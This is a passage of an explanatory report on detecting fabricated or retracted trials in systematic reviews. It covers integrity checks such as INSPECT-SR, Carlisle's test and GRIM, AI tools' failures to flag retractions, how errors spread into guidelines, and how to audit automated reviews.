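Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people independently assess every eligible trial before anyone extracts data. In user testing, 40 people took a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that rate, two people would need a combined 15 hours to assess ten trials, plus time to settle their differences.

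Before choosing the 21 checks, the project team tested 72 candidates on 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. The assessors had some concerns about the authenticity of 24 trials and serious concerns about another 6. Only 2 of these 30 trials had a retraction or expression of concern, so a reviewer who relied on such notices would have accepted the other 28.

The exercise also tested whether risk-of-bias ratings identify the same trials, and they did not. The only association the team found was in the opposite direction, with assessors more often having concerns about trials that the Cochrane reviewers had rated at low or unclear risk for allocation concealment (keeping the next patient's group secret until the patient has joined). This result may be chance, since the team examined several items, but nothing suggested that a good rating indicates a genuine trial.

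The figure of 30 out of 95 trials may overstate the problem. For nearly half the reviews, the assessors knew little or nothing about the medical topic, and they probably misapplied some statistical checks. For example, a P value recalculated from rounded means can differ from the published one even when the published one is correct. Removing all 30 trials left 11 of the 50 meta-analyses with no trials, but more than half had contained only one to begin with.

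No one knows how many fabricated trials the final tool would catch. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the checks largely by consensus, and kept for further discussion only those that at least 80% of surveyed experts rated as useful. They caution against measuring the tool's accuracy by whether its verdicts match retractions, because retraction is a partly arbitrary editorial decision. When the tool flags an unretracted trial, the journal may have failed to act. Evaluators therefore lack a good reference standard.

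### The ivermectin review

During the Covid-19 pandemic, systematic reviews suggested that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, greatly reduced deaths from the disease, but they relied in part on trials that later looked untrustworthy. Mo and colleagues describe how Cochrane reviewers studying the drug responded by developing an integrity screen, the Research Integrity Assessment. It has six domains: retraction, prospective registration, ethics approval, plausibility of the author group, adequate reporting and plausibility of the results.

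The reviewers applied the screen while deciding which trials were eligible. In the first update, it excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, and the review found no clear effect on deaths. Some of the excluded trials may have been genuine, since researchers can register a real trial late. But later high-quality evidence supports the screened result, as Wilkinson and colleagues report that it appears to show a modest benefit or none.

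### Carlisle's baseline test

Two of the checks on results are purely mathematical, so software can run them on every trial. One is Carlisle's test of the table describing patients at the start of a trial. If the allocation was truly random, the groups differ in characteristics such as age and weight only by chance, and the P values for these differences should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many low values mean that the groups are suspiciously different, and too many high values mean that they are suspiciously alike.

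The test converts each of the k P values into a z-score and combines them:

combined z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

Suppose a trial reports eight baseline variables, each with a P value of 0.90. Any one of these P values is unremarkable. Each corresponds to a z-score of 1.28, so the combined z-score is 3.6, and random allocation would produce groups this similar in only about 1 trial in 7,000.

That figure assumes the variables are independent, but heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure. If the z-scores have a correlation of r, the divisor becomes √(k + k(k − 1)r). With r = 0.4, the combined z falls to 1.9, and 1 honest trial in 32 would produce such a result.

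Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied the test to 568 trials from all fields of medicine that were added to PubMed in February 2022. They counted a trial as extreme if its combined value fell in the outer 5% at either end, so 10% of properly randomised trials should be extreme. They found that 26.2% were, mostly because the groups were too different rather than too similar.

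Fraud is only one possible explanation. In about a fifth of the extreme trials, the pattern disappeared when Klang and Olsson assumed the authors had confused standard errors with standard deviations. Correcting for this mistake, which can also give a trial 25 times its proper weight in a meta-analysis, lowered the share of extreme trials to 20.6%. In a separate analysis, assuming a correlation of 0.4 between all baseline variables lowered the share from 26.2% to 17.1%, and assuming a correlation of 0.8 lowered it to 9.2%, which would leave no excess. Klang and Olsson consider correlations that high unlikely across a whole trial.

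The test also misses most trials with false data. In Carlisle's audit, 61 of the 73 trials found to have false data had a combined P value above 0.01, the threshold below which one leading journal investigates. Carlisle found false data in 12 of the 25 trials below that threshold, although many of the others may have had no spreadsheet to check.

### GRIM

GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported mean is arithmetically possible. The sum of 15 whole-number scores is a whole number, so their mean must be a whole number divided by 15. A sum of 51 gives a mean of 3.40 and a sum of 52 gives 3.47, so a paper that reports a mean of 3.45 from 15 such scores contains an error.

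When the mean of n scores is reported to two decimal places, only about n of the 100 possible endings can occur. An invented mean with a random ending therefore has an 85% chance of failing the test in a group of 15 patients and a 49% chance in a group of 51, about the group size in the median trial of Klang and Olsson's sample. With 100 patients or more, every ending is possible and the test detects nothing. The test also needs whole-number data, which rules out many laboratory values.

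Honest papers can also fail the GRIM test. If four of the 15 patients skipped the question and this was accidentally left out of the paper, GRIM would flag a mean of 3.45 as impossible, even though 11 scores can produce it (38 / 11 = 3.45).

### Plausible data with correct arithmetic

All these calculations detect only careless fabrication. If someone generates 400 imaginary patients by computer, divides them at random and calculates every figure from the resulting spreadsheet, the trial will pass GRIM. Its P values will be correct, and the baseline test will flag it no more often than it flags honest trials. Mo and colleagues identify this as the main limitation of the statistical tools, including SPRITE, which reconstructs possible datasets from published summaries, and Statcheck, which recalculates P values.

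Asking for patient-level data may not help much against a fabricator who simulates the data with a program. Carlisle often recognised false spreadsheets by repeated sequences and copied blocks, which appear when people type or paste data but not when a program simulates them. The remaining checks are whether an ethics committee approved the trial, whether the hospital could have recruited 400 such patients in six months, and whether the authors answer letters. These checks take the most time and knowledge of the field.

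### False accusations

A failed check shows that something in a paper is wrong or improbable, but not why. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that only an investigation can distinguish honest error from fraud, and that readers mainly need to know whether a publication is reliable. INSPECT-SR's developers likewise state that it is not a test for fraud and that concerns about a trial are not an accusation.

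The distinction matters because routine screening produces many false alarms. With Klang and Olsson's limits, a review of 20 properly randomised trials has an 88% chance of containing at least one with an extreme baseline result. Software that excluded such trials automatically could distort the pooled result as much as a search that missed them.

Judging trials by their authors or institutions could also introduce bias. Carlisle was less willing to believe a trial if its authors had already submitted a zombie trial, and wondered whether this had magnified a personal bias against submissions from China and Egypt. A classifier trained on past retractions could acquire the same bias and apply it to thousands of papers. Mo and colleagues warn that signals based on authors or institutions are especially likely to harm innocent researchers. They want software to decide only which trials people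 should examine first.

### Whether AI tools notice retracted papers

Most tests of AI in this area measure whether a tool recognises papers that a journal has already retracted. Language models that rely on memory do badly. Thelwall (2026, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide attention. All the retractions were old enough to have been in the training data. The models described 82%, 84% and 88% of the articles as not retracted.

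Using several models would have helped little, because they mostly failed on the same articles. All three missed the same 125 of the 161 retracted articles, compared with 98 expected if their errors had been independent. The best single model recognised 29 retractions, and the three together recognised 36. When a model recognised a retraction, the reasons it gave were often wrong.

Models also tend to accept claims from retracted papers. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that when ChatGPT was asked directly about such claims, it called them true, partially true or consistent with research almost two thirds of the time. It called them false in 1% of cases.

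Tools that search the web or a database could check whether a paper has been retracted, but many have not done so. In 2025, MIT Technology Review tested research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Elicit used 5 of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning a retraction. Consensus has since added retraction data from several sources.

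Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted articles, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article itself, then asked whether and why it had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for 8 articles. Three tools made for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not get all five right for any article.

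The overviews and lists are closest to what a review system does. Retracted articles appeared in them without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases, depending on the tool. The tools may be worse at recognising retractions than these figures suggest, because leaving an article out counted as correct even if the tool had simply not found it.

Results also depend on how well known the retraction is. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay tested various search tools on a famous retracted paper. Elicit's paper search and Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction, while scite assistant, SciSpace and Undermind summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction. Scopus AI left the paper out of its results without notifying the user. This protects the review but prevents the user from checking whether the exclusion was right.

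These tests used deliberately chosen retracted papers, so the percentages do not predict how many will turn up in an ordinary review. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI systems by the share of their supporting citations that are either not retracted or cited with a warning. It notes that on broad tests, a system that ignored retractions would often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare. The score is informative only on topics where retracted papers are concentrated.

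### Tests of automated trustworthiness checks

A short program can identify retracted trials without a language model by comparing the list of included trials with the Retraction Watch database, which is available for download. This would improve on current practice. In VITALITY, 324 of the 847 reviews (38%) came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. The reviewers could have found many of these retraction notices by checking for them.

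Finding fabricated trials that nobody has retracted is much harder, and there is far less evidence on how well AI does it. Thelwall tried a related task by asking the same three models whether articles in eight journals contained clear errors in their methods. The models flagged 58% to nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the model and journal. In a manual check of 30 articles, only two had alleged errors that seemed both plausible and serious. The models were small enough to run locally, and current ones would probably be more selective.

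Another tool, bayesma, automates four of the 21 INSPECT-SR checks: the baseline test, the consistency of patient numbers, GRIM and the recalculation of P values. A person has to judge the other 17. Simulated data with correct arithmetic would pass the four automated checks, so a clean result from them alone is weak evidence that a trial is genuine.

In *Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments*, Markovic, Indukuri and Sripada (2026) present INSPECT-AI, a language-model tool that helps people work through the INSPECT-SR framework and records how they reached each judgement. They have released 140 assessments that experts made with the tool, covering 95 trial publications. Others can use the records to trace a disputed judgement, but they are less suitable for measuring the tool's accuracy, because the experts had its help and may have repeated its mistakes.

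Three journals already use Scancar and colleagues' classifier in their submission systems, where people make the final decision. Its published evaluation includes no comparable results for trials because the model has not been trained to recognize paper-mill trials.

### Whether automation makes the problem worse

In these studies, AI research tools often presented retracted papers without a warning, and human reviewers often pooled retracted trials. None of the studies planted fabricated trials in an end-to-end system and compared the result with a human team's, so any claim about whether automated reviews include more of them is an inference.

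Automated risk-of-bias ratings imitate human ones, which is one reason to expect them to miss fabricated trials. otto-SR agreed almost perfectly with its reference standard for randomised trials, and *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that the model agreed with people about randomisation roughly as well as people agree with each other. If human ratings do not identify problematic trials, a system that reproduces them won't either. It will rate invented randomisation as sound if the trial report describes a sound method.

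Checking whether trials are trustworthy also takes time. AutoSynthesis goes from question to report in half an hour, which is less time than one person needs to assess a single trial with INSPECT-SR. A team that adopts such a system to save time may be reluctant to add 15 hours of checking for ten trials. Automated systems that find more eligible studies, as otto-SR did, add to this work because each additional study needs its own trustworthiness assessment before anyone can treat it as a gain.

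Human reviewers extracting data might notice an oddity, such as the same table in two papers, that a program told to fill in fields would miss. How often this happens is unknown, and even experts miss problems. Carlisle overlooked false data in spreadsheets on first reading, and the reviewers in VITALITY had pooled trials that were already retracted. Software that looked up every retraction and recalculated every P value might well catch more problems than a typical team does now.

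Fabricators can also use AI, and Mo and colleagues expect language models to produce convincing trial reports that avoid the usual warning signs. In Scancar's data, the number of flagged cancer papers peaked in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and then declined slightly. The decline could mean that publishers have become better at keeping paper mills out, that the mills have switched to wording the classifier doesn't recognise, or that PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers. Fabricators could also use INSPECT-SR's published list of 21 checks to make better forgeries. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the tool to expose and deter many more fake trials than it helps to create, reasoning that many fabricators so far have probably assumed that nobody would look.

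## How errors spread to guidelines and return to later reviews

An error in a review can spread in two ways. In one-way spread, a review includes a false trial, a guideline adopts the review's result, and the error goes no further. This can affect many patients, but correcting the guideline stops it. In a feedback loop, a later review uses the earlier review's output and can pass the same error on again, so the error can keep circulating long after people have forgotten its source.

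### From trials to guidelines

Most of the evidence on how errors spread concerns retracted trials, because a retraction notice identifies the faulty trial and researchers can then trace its citations. Miscopied numbers and omitted studies usually have no such notice, so nobody knows how far these errors spread.

In the VITALITY study, Xu and colleagues found that 312 of the 1,330 retracted trials they examined had ended up in 847 systematic reviews. In 68 of these reviews, at least one pooled result changed substantially when the retracted trials were removed. A change counted as substantial if the effect reversed direction and was statistically significant before the removal, after it, or both, or if no trials were left to pool. Having no trials left could account for many of the 218 meta-analyses that changed substantially, since 205 of the meta-analyses eligible for the study had pooled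 only retracted trials.

Evidence from the 68 reviews then appeared in 157 guideline documents, mostly practice guidelines (89) and consensus statements (42). Xu and colleagues summarise this as about three reviews per retracted trial and about three guidelines per distorted review. From their counts, the averages are 2.7 reviews and 2.3 guidelines. The average of 2.7 covers only retracted trials that at least one review had pooled, and across all 1,330 retracted trials it falls to 0.6.

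A guideline that uses a distorted review can still give good advice. A 2014 anaesthesia guideline used the review of drugs against nausea after surgery, which lost 16 of 19 trials in one comparison, but the panel did not use the result of that comparison. Another review compared two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, by the number of dominant follicles, the ones likely to release an egg. Leaving out one retracted trial changed the difference from −0.40 (−1.68 to 0.89) to +0.20 (0.17 to 0.23). A 2019 guideline that used this review advises against giving letrozole's class of drugs alone to couples with unexplained infertility, on the grounds that it offers no benefit over clomiphene. That advice may still be right, because an extra 0.2 follicles doesn't show that more women become pregnant.

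A smaller study by Graña Possamai and colleagues, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2025, looked directly at clinical meaning. The researchers took 50 reviews that had pooled retracted studies, all from leading medical journals, and recalculated 166 meta-analyses. According to CRESS, the French research centre whose methods team ran the study, 68% of the reviews had incorrect results in their abstracts, but the interpretation would have changed in a clinically meaningful way in only 14%. Of the recalculated effects, 96% lay within the original confidence intervals.

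Studies by the most-retracted researchers also seem to be rare in Cochrane reviews. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* searched 9,323 reviews for studies by people with 24 or more retractions and found them in the meta-analyses of 32 (0.3%). This is little evidence of how often reviews include studies by fabricators who have not been caught.

### The Pharmakon papers

Papers from a suspected paper mill can reach guidelines without passing through a systematic review. *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) followed nearly 2,000 publications linked to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes the network, which looked like a research collaboration, as a scheme for selling authorship. Policy documents cited 57 of the papers, clinical guidelines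 cited 12 and patents cited 480.

The 12 papers cited in guidelines are about 0.6% of the total, and the guideline writers did not screen them out. This figure doesn't measure how many guidelines went wrong, because a citation may support a recommendation or only a background remark, and a paper with purchased authorship can still contain real data.

Over 90% of the 278 authors McIntosh traced kept publishing after the network was exposed in August 2022, and 23% had a link to a grant. *Beyond Retractions* (2026), a case study of the same network, describes authors who cited one another and acknowledged a fake funder. Such citations can make a paper look established to readers and can raise its rank in search tools that favor highly cited work.

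### Why so few reviews are corrected

Mo and colleagues write that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. They cite a randomised trial of e-mail alerts, but the figure matches a different study, published in 2022, of 587 reviews and guidelines that had cited retracted trials. Of those that had used a trial in their evidence synthesis before its retraction, 9 of 196 reviews (5%) and 2 of 43 guidelines were later corrected or retracted. Another 127 reviews and guidelines had used an already retracted trial without any caution, and none of them were corrected.

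Leading journals do somewhat better. Prescrire, a French bulletin on medicines, reports that Graña Possamai and colleagues originally found 61 affected reviews, of which 11 (18%) had been corrected or retracted. They recalculated the other 50.

The e-mail trial tested whether authors act when told that their work relies on retracted trials. The researchers contacted the teams behind 86 reviews and guidelines that relied on 27 such trials, mostly about bone disease, and about half replied. A year later, nine publications had a notice, a letter or a retraction. Readers had been alerted in only four of the 39 publications whose findings would probably change substantially without those trials. Some authors answered that their paper was too old to matter or that they lacked the resources for a new analysis. In five of the nine cases, the original publication had no link to the notice or letter,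 so a person or program that opened it would still find the uncorrected version.

DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre also had little success in a much larger experiment, *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*. They randomised 15,921 retracted articles and sent 246,749 e-mails to people who had cited those in one group. Over the following year, these articles attracted about as many new citations as the others. Of the people who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions. Many of the new citations probably came from people who had received no e-mail, so the result doesn't mean that authors ignore warnings.

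Papers that cite retracted work rarely warn readers about the retraction. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites an analysis in which over 94% of citations to already retracted biomedical papers did not mention it. Even retracting a review may not stop its use. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that papers continued to cite 28 retracted reviews about as often as other retracted work, with a median of three citations after retraction.

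### First loop: reviews that copy earlier reviews

An updated review can inherit mistakes from the previous version's data tables. *Updating Cochrane reviews*, a conference abstract, describes a team that went back to the original papers and found errors in the inherited data on deaths, blood pressure and cholesterol. Five studies were also in the wrong category. The pooled differences did not change much. The team needed 36 hours to check and re-enter 7,200 pieces of data from 55 studies.

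There is direct evidence that earlier reviews contain errors that later ones could inherit. The team caught them in this case, but one abstract cannot show how often others copy data without checking it, or how often reviewers take numbers from a different group's review.

AI systems could make such copying more common without anyone deciding on it. An earlier meta-analysis often has all the numbers in one table, while the trial reports spread them over text, figures and supplements. A system that cannot obtain a trial's PDF might take the result from the older review, and the provenance link would then lead to a real table containing that number. Software can also make copying less common. Re-extracting 55 studies takes little work when a program does it, so a well-designed system has less reason to copy than a tired reviewer does.

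### Second loop: invented references

When an author cites a paper that doesn't exist, others may copy the reference without looking for the paper. The largest count of such references comes from an audit that Topaz and colleagues published in The Lancet in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software scanned about 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026. It could check 97.1 million references and classified 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated.

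The audit's rates use two different units:

| | 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | 4 | 56.9 |
| Papers with at least one, per 10,000 papers | 3.5 | 36 |

The second row converts CIDRAP's figures of one paper in 2,828 and one in 277. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* shows that the widely quoted rise from 4 to 57 counts hallucinated references, so it doesn't mean that 57 in 10,000 papers contain one. The rise is steep either way, about 14-fold for references and 10-fold for papers.

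CIDRAP also reports rates of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 for other papers, but doesn't clearly state the unit. The unit must be papers with at least one fabricated reference, because 11 in 10,000 papers had one over the whole period, which fits the two rates if about one paper in ten is a review. If the unit were fabricated references, the overall average of 16 per 10,000 papers would fit only if nearly every paper were a review. Review articles include narrative overviews as well as systematic reviews. They also tend to have long reference lists, so a single reference in a review may be no more likely to be fabricated than one in another paper.

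Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists several limits of the audit. It covered only references with a PubMed identifier. About 91% of the references the software flagged were fabricated, but nobody estimated how many fabricated references it missed. The audit also did not establish the cause of the increase. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, when papers written with the help of language models would have started to appear, but paper mills may also have contributed.

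Fabricated references are hard to spot by reading. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and each of the 18 had a title on the paper's narrow topic, real urologists as authors and a plausible year.

The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* states that other articles have cited some of these invented works, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. This loop is therefore documented, although the university, where one of the auditors works, gives no number. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Publicity does not guarantee a correction either. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a pharmacy journal paper that cited a nonexistent Nature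 article attributed to one of the site's founders. A year later, the reference was still there.

An invented reference normally has no results to extract, so it is more likely to distort a review's text than its pooled estimate. It could distort the estimate if a system accepted another paper's description of the study as data. For example, if a paper states that "a 2024 trial found a 30% reduction in deaths" and the trial doesn't exist, a careless system could still extract the 30% reduction as a result.

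### Third loop: AI search that finds AI-written reviews

The third possible loop begins when someone posts an AI-written review online. An AI search tool retrieves it for the next review, whose author may also post the result. Parts of this loop exist. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a network that used language models to rephrase genuine research, then posted the papers on preprint servers to inflate citation counts. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found one of these papers on Google Scholar while checking who had cited her work. AI research tools have also used retracted papers in their answers without a warning. AutoSynthesis pooled a preprint from a site that the human experts had not searched.

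None of these cases shows an error passing from one automated review to another, so the complete loop is still a conjecture. Most protocols would exclude an AI-written review from the pooled analysis because they admit only primary studies. The review could still influence which trials the next team looks for, or supply numbers for a trial whose report the software could not open.

### Fourth loop: models trained on flawed reviews

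A language model that has read a flawed review during training may repeat its claims when working on a new one. In Thelwall's test, three models described most of the retracted articles as not retracted, which suggests that a later correction can have little effect on a model. But those models judged titles and abstracts from memory. A model that is given the trial report to extract data from may well follow the report instead.

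This loop is the most speculative of the four, but it would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could take trials that a well-known review misreported and have models extract the same results from the original papers. If the models returned the review's wrong number more often than other wrong numbers from the same paper, memorization of the review would be a likely cause.

Flawed reviews can also influence a system without being in its training data. Developers often test several prompts against a published review and keep the one whose results agree best. If the review recorded hospital deaths as 90-day deaths, a prompt that makes the same mistake will score higher, and the developers will use that prompt in every later review.

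### A simple model of the loops

A simple formula shows what determines whether such an error dies out or multiplies. It is an illustration, because nobody has measured most of its inputs. Suppose m later reviews use a flawed review as a source, each copies the error with probability r, and somebody corrects the flawed review before they use it with probability k. Then:

new flawed reviews per flawed review = m·r·(1 − k)

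| Situation | m | r | k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Half as much copying | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Corrections as common as in leading journals | 10 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Half of flawed reviews corrected | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Three times as many reviews, a quarter of the copying | 30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.4 |

With the starting values, one flawed review leads to 1.9 others, those lead to 3.6, and those to 6.9. The growth must eventually stop because the number of reviews on a topic is limited. If each flawed review leads to fewer than one other on average, the error dies out, but this can be slow. At 0.95, each round is only 5% smaller than the one before, and the chain would produce 20 flawed reviews in total, counting the first.

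Checking before copying helps more here than correcting afterwards. Halving r brings the result below 1, but the correction rate would have to rise from 5% to more than 50% to have the same effect. Even 5% is probably too optimistic for ordinary errors such as a misread table, which have no public notice, because it comes from reviews with retracted trials, which did. It also includes corrections that came too late for anyone who had already copied the result.

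Automation makes reviews easier to produce, so more get written and m rises. It also makes it easier to re-extract data from the trial reports, which could bring r close to zero. The last row of the table shows that even a large fall in copying may not offset growth in the number of reviews.

The formula leaves out errors that recur without being copied, as when several teams use the same model and it misreads the same table. Correcting one team's review does not correct the others, and no citation connects them.

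### Several reviews with one error

A guideline panel will trust a conclusion more when three reviews reach it than when only one does. This is reasonable if the reviews are independent, but reviews of the same question mostly pool the same trials. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* describes a retracted study that was included in four systematic reviews. Anyone comparing the four would have seen agreement that came partly from that study.

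In the five-trial example, typing −0.20 instead of −0.10 for trial C changed the pooled risk ratio from 0.84 (0.69 to 1.01) to 0.82 (0.68 to 0.99). If two later reviews copy that table, the guideline panel has three significant results, all from the same patients. Pooling them as if they were independent would give 0.82 (0.74 to 0.92), with a P value of about 0.0005, while the correct data give P = 0.06.

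Partial overlap has a weaker effect of the same kind. If n reviews are equally precise and the correlation between the errors in their estimates is c, they are worth this many independent reviews:

effective number of reviews = n / (1 + (n − 1)·c)

Three reviews with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.15 independent ones, and a hundred such reviews would be worth only 1.25.

A guideline panel can detect shared trials by comparing the lists of trials in each review, but a shared extraction error is harder to detect. Two reviews by different authors in different countries may both cite the original trial reports and still contain the same wrong number because both teams used the same model. Unless both reviews report which model extracted the data, the panel has no way to distinguish this agreement from that of two people who read the trial report correctly.

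### Reviews that are updated continually

Reviewers update a living systematic review whenever relevant new evidence appears, instead of every few years. Automation makes this much less work. Frequent updates can speed up both the inclusion of a bad trial and its removal.

For retracted trials, the two effects can cancel out exactly. Suppose a journal publishes a fabricated trial and retracts it 21 months later, about the median delay in VITALITY. A review updated every month includes the trial almost at once and drops it soon after the retraction, so the trial affects the review for about 21 months. A review updated every three years has a 58% chance (21/36) of an update during those 21 months. If it includes the trial then, the trial stays in until the next update, 36 months later. On average, the trial affects this review for 0.58 × 36 months, which is also 21 months.

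This assumes that every update rechecks the trials already in the review. If updates only add new trials, the monthly review will include and keep every trial that is later retracted, while the three-yearly one will avoid the 42% that journals retract before its next search. Rechecking once isn't enough either. Xu and colleagues noticed that journals retracted further trials after some Cochrane reviews had already removed retracted ones in an update.

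Extraction errors aren't announced the way retractions are, so an update corrects them only if someone extracts the old data again. Few human teams would spend 36 hours on that every month. A program could do it, and any number that changed between two runs would be worth checking by hand. Comparing runs would not reveal an error if the program misread a table the same way each time.

Guidelines also tend to lag behind the reviews they rely on. If a panel used the March version of a living review, the fabricated trial remains in the panel's evidence even if it is gone from the April version. Patients benefit from the faster correction only once the panel rechecks the review.

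## How to audit an automated review

An auditor searches a finished or nearly finished review for errors that the normal checks missed. The auditor needs the protocol, the trial reports, the extracted data, the pooling code and a list of the records the screener rejected. Nobody can audit the screening without that list, so the team should make sure beforehand that the software saves it.

The order of the steps matters because a study found late has to go through every later step, and re-extracting data from a trial that turns out to be retracted wastes time. The table gives a suggested order for a review that screened 10,000 records and included ten trials.

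| Step | What it can catch | What it usually misses | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace studies known to be relevant | a search or criterion that fails badly | studies unlike the known ones | 1 |
| 2. Search again by other routes | studies the first search did not find | trials nobody published | 8 |
| 3. Re-read a random sample of rejected records | a screener that loses many studies | the loss of a few studies | 5 |
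| 4. Check retractions, registrations and trustworthiness | retracted trials, switched outcomes, careless fabrication | careful fabrication | 20 |
| 5. Recalculate by code | impossible or contradictory numbers | genuine numbers in the wrong place | 1 |
| 6. Extract the decisive values again, blind | misplaced numbers that affect the conclusion | mistakes that both readers make | 5 |
| 7. Check a random sample of the other values | frequent or recurring errors | rare errors | 5 |
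| 8. Rerun the extraction with a different model | errors peculiar to one model | errors that models share | 2 |
| 9. Plant errors during steps 3 and 7 | inattentive checkers | errors unlike the planted ones | 2 |

The hours for step 4 are based on measured times of 45 minutes per person per trial for INSPECT-SR and 27 minutes per trial for checking a model's comparison of outcomes. The other figures are guesses that assume 30 seconds per abstract with two readers, two minutes per extracted value, half an hour per trial for the main results, and one working day for the extra searches.

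### Known studies and second searches

The easiest check uses a list of studies that the review ought to contain. The auditor collects them from older reviews and from specialists, then finds out whether the review included each one and, if not, at which step it was dropped. The list should leave out any study the team used to write the search or adjust the prompt, because the system will almost certainly find those.

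Ren and colleagues used their system to redo a published meta-analysis of 29 colorectal cancer trials, which gave them a known list to check its results against. The models agreed to include 12 of the trials and disagreed about 9, which went to human reviewers, and a web search found 1 more. The remaining 7 were not in ClinicalTrials.gov, the system's main source, mostly because they dated from before 2007. Re-reading the rejected records would not have revealed this gap, because those 7 trials were not among them.

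*Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries*, a review of surgery for a pelvic fracture, used ChatGPT to screen 420 records by title alone, and ChatGPT proposed rejecting 304 of them. The reviewers confirmed that every study on a list drawn up in advance had gone through to the next stage. They also re-read 27 rejected titles whose wording suggested they might be relevant, and found no mistakes.

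A system that keeps all of 20 known studies could still be losing up to 14% of similar studies (the 95% upper bound). Studies the auditor doesn't already know about are probably harder to find.

A second search addresses part of this problem. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*, first found 44 studies by searching only PubMed, then found 4 more in Europe PMC and Scopus. Re-reading 100 of the records their AI screener had rejected added only 1 more study.

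Two searches also allow a rough estimate of what both have missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the first search finds 48 relevant studies, the second finds 30, and 27 appear in both, then:

estimated total = 48 × 30 / 27 ≈ 53

Together the two searches found 51 studies, so about 2 are still missing. This estimate assumes the searches are independent, but in practice both tend to find the same well-indexed studies, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

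In citation searching, the auditor reads the reference lists of the included studies and looks up later papers that cite them. This can recover a paper whose wording matched none of the search terms, but it favors work that others have cited. *Searching smarter, not harder* describes a team that relied on citation and reference checks to fill gaps left by its AI searches. At a later stage, a second screener re-read 9 of the 18 papers that the first had rejected and disagreed about one.

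### Sampling the rejected records

If a share p of the rejected records is relevant, the chance that a random sample of n records contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so:

95% upper bound after finding none ≈ 3 / n

In the 10,000-record example, the screener kept 48 relevant studies and rejected about 9,740 records, 2 of them relevant. An auditor who reads 300 rejected records and finds no relevant studies can conclude that fewer than 3/300, or 1%, are relevant. But 1% of 9,740 is 97 studies, twice as many as the review found, so this sample is compatible with a sensitivity of 33% as well as the actual 96%. The sample had a 6% chance of containing either of the 2 wrongly rejected studies.

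A stronger conclusion requires much more reading:

| Sensitivity to rule out | Missed studies to rule out | Records to read without finding one |
|---|---|---|
| below 50% | 49 or more | 580 |
| below 80% | 13 or more | 2,010 |
| below 90% | 6 or more | 3,830 |
| below 95% | 3 or more | 6,150 |

Two people who each read all 6,150 abstracts, at 30 seconds per abstract, would need about 100 hours in total. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls random samples the method of choice when someone needs a statistical guarantee, as in some legal contexts.

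Two real audits from 2026 used much smaller samples. Lee and Kim re-read 100 of the 339 PubMed search records that their screener, Claude Sonnet 5, had rejected. Murase, Sugama and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Integrative Decision-Making Frameworks in Advanced Cancer Care*, re-read 151 of about 1,500 records that fixed rules and an AI filter had removed.

| Audit | Wrong rejections in the sample | 95% upper bound | Wrong rejections this allows | Included in the review |
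|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | 2 of 100 | 7.0% | about 24 | 44 from that search |
| Murase and colleagues | 1 of 151 | 3.66% | about 55 | 82 |

Murase and colleagues had preregistered a limit of 5%, so their filter passed. However, 5% of the 1,500 rejected records is 75, almost as many as the review included. Some of those 75 would have failed at the full-text stage, but a percentage of the rejected records is still a poor criterion. It would be better to limit the number of lost studies relative to the number found.

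An audit of a very small sample can easily miss a high error rate. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a single-author review of AI for wildlife cameras, planned to screen everything again if the audit found three or more errors. The author re-checked 16 exclusions and 25 inclusions and found no errors. If 10% of the exclusions had been wrong, a sample of 16 would have contained three or more errors only 21% of the time.

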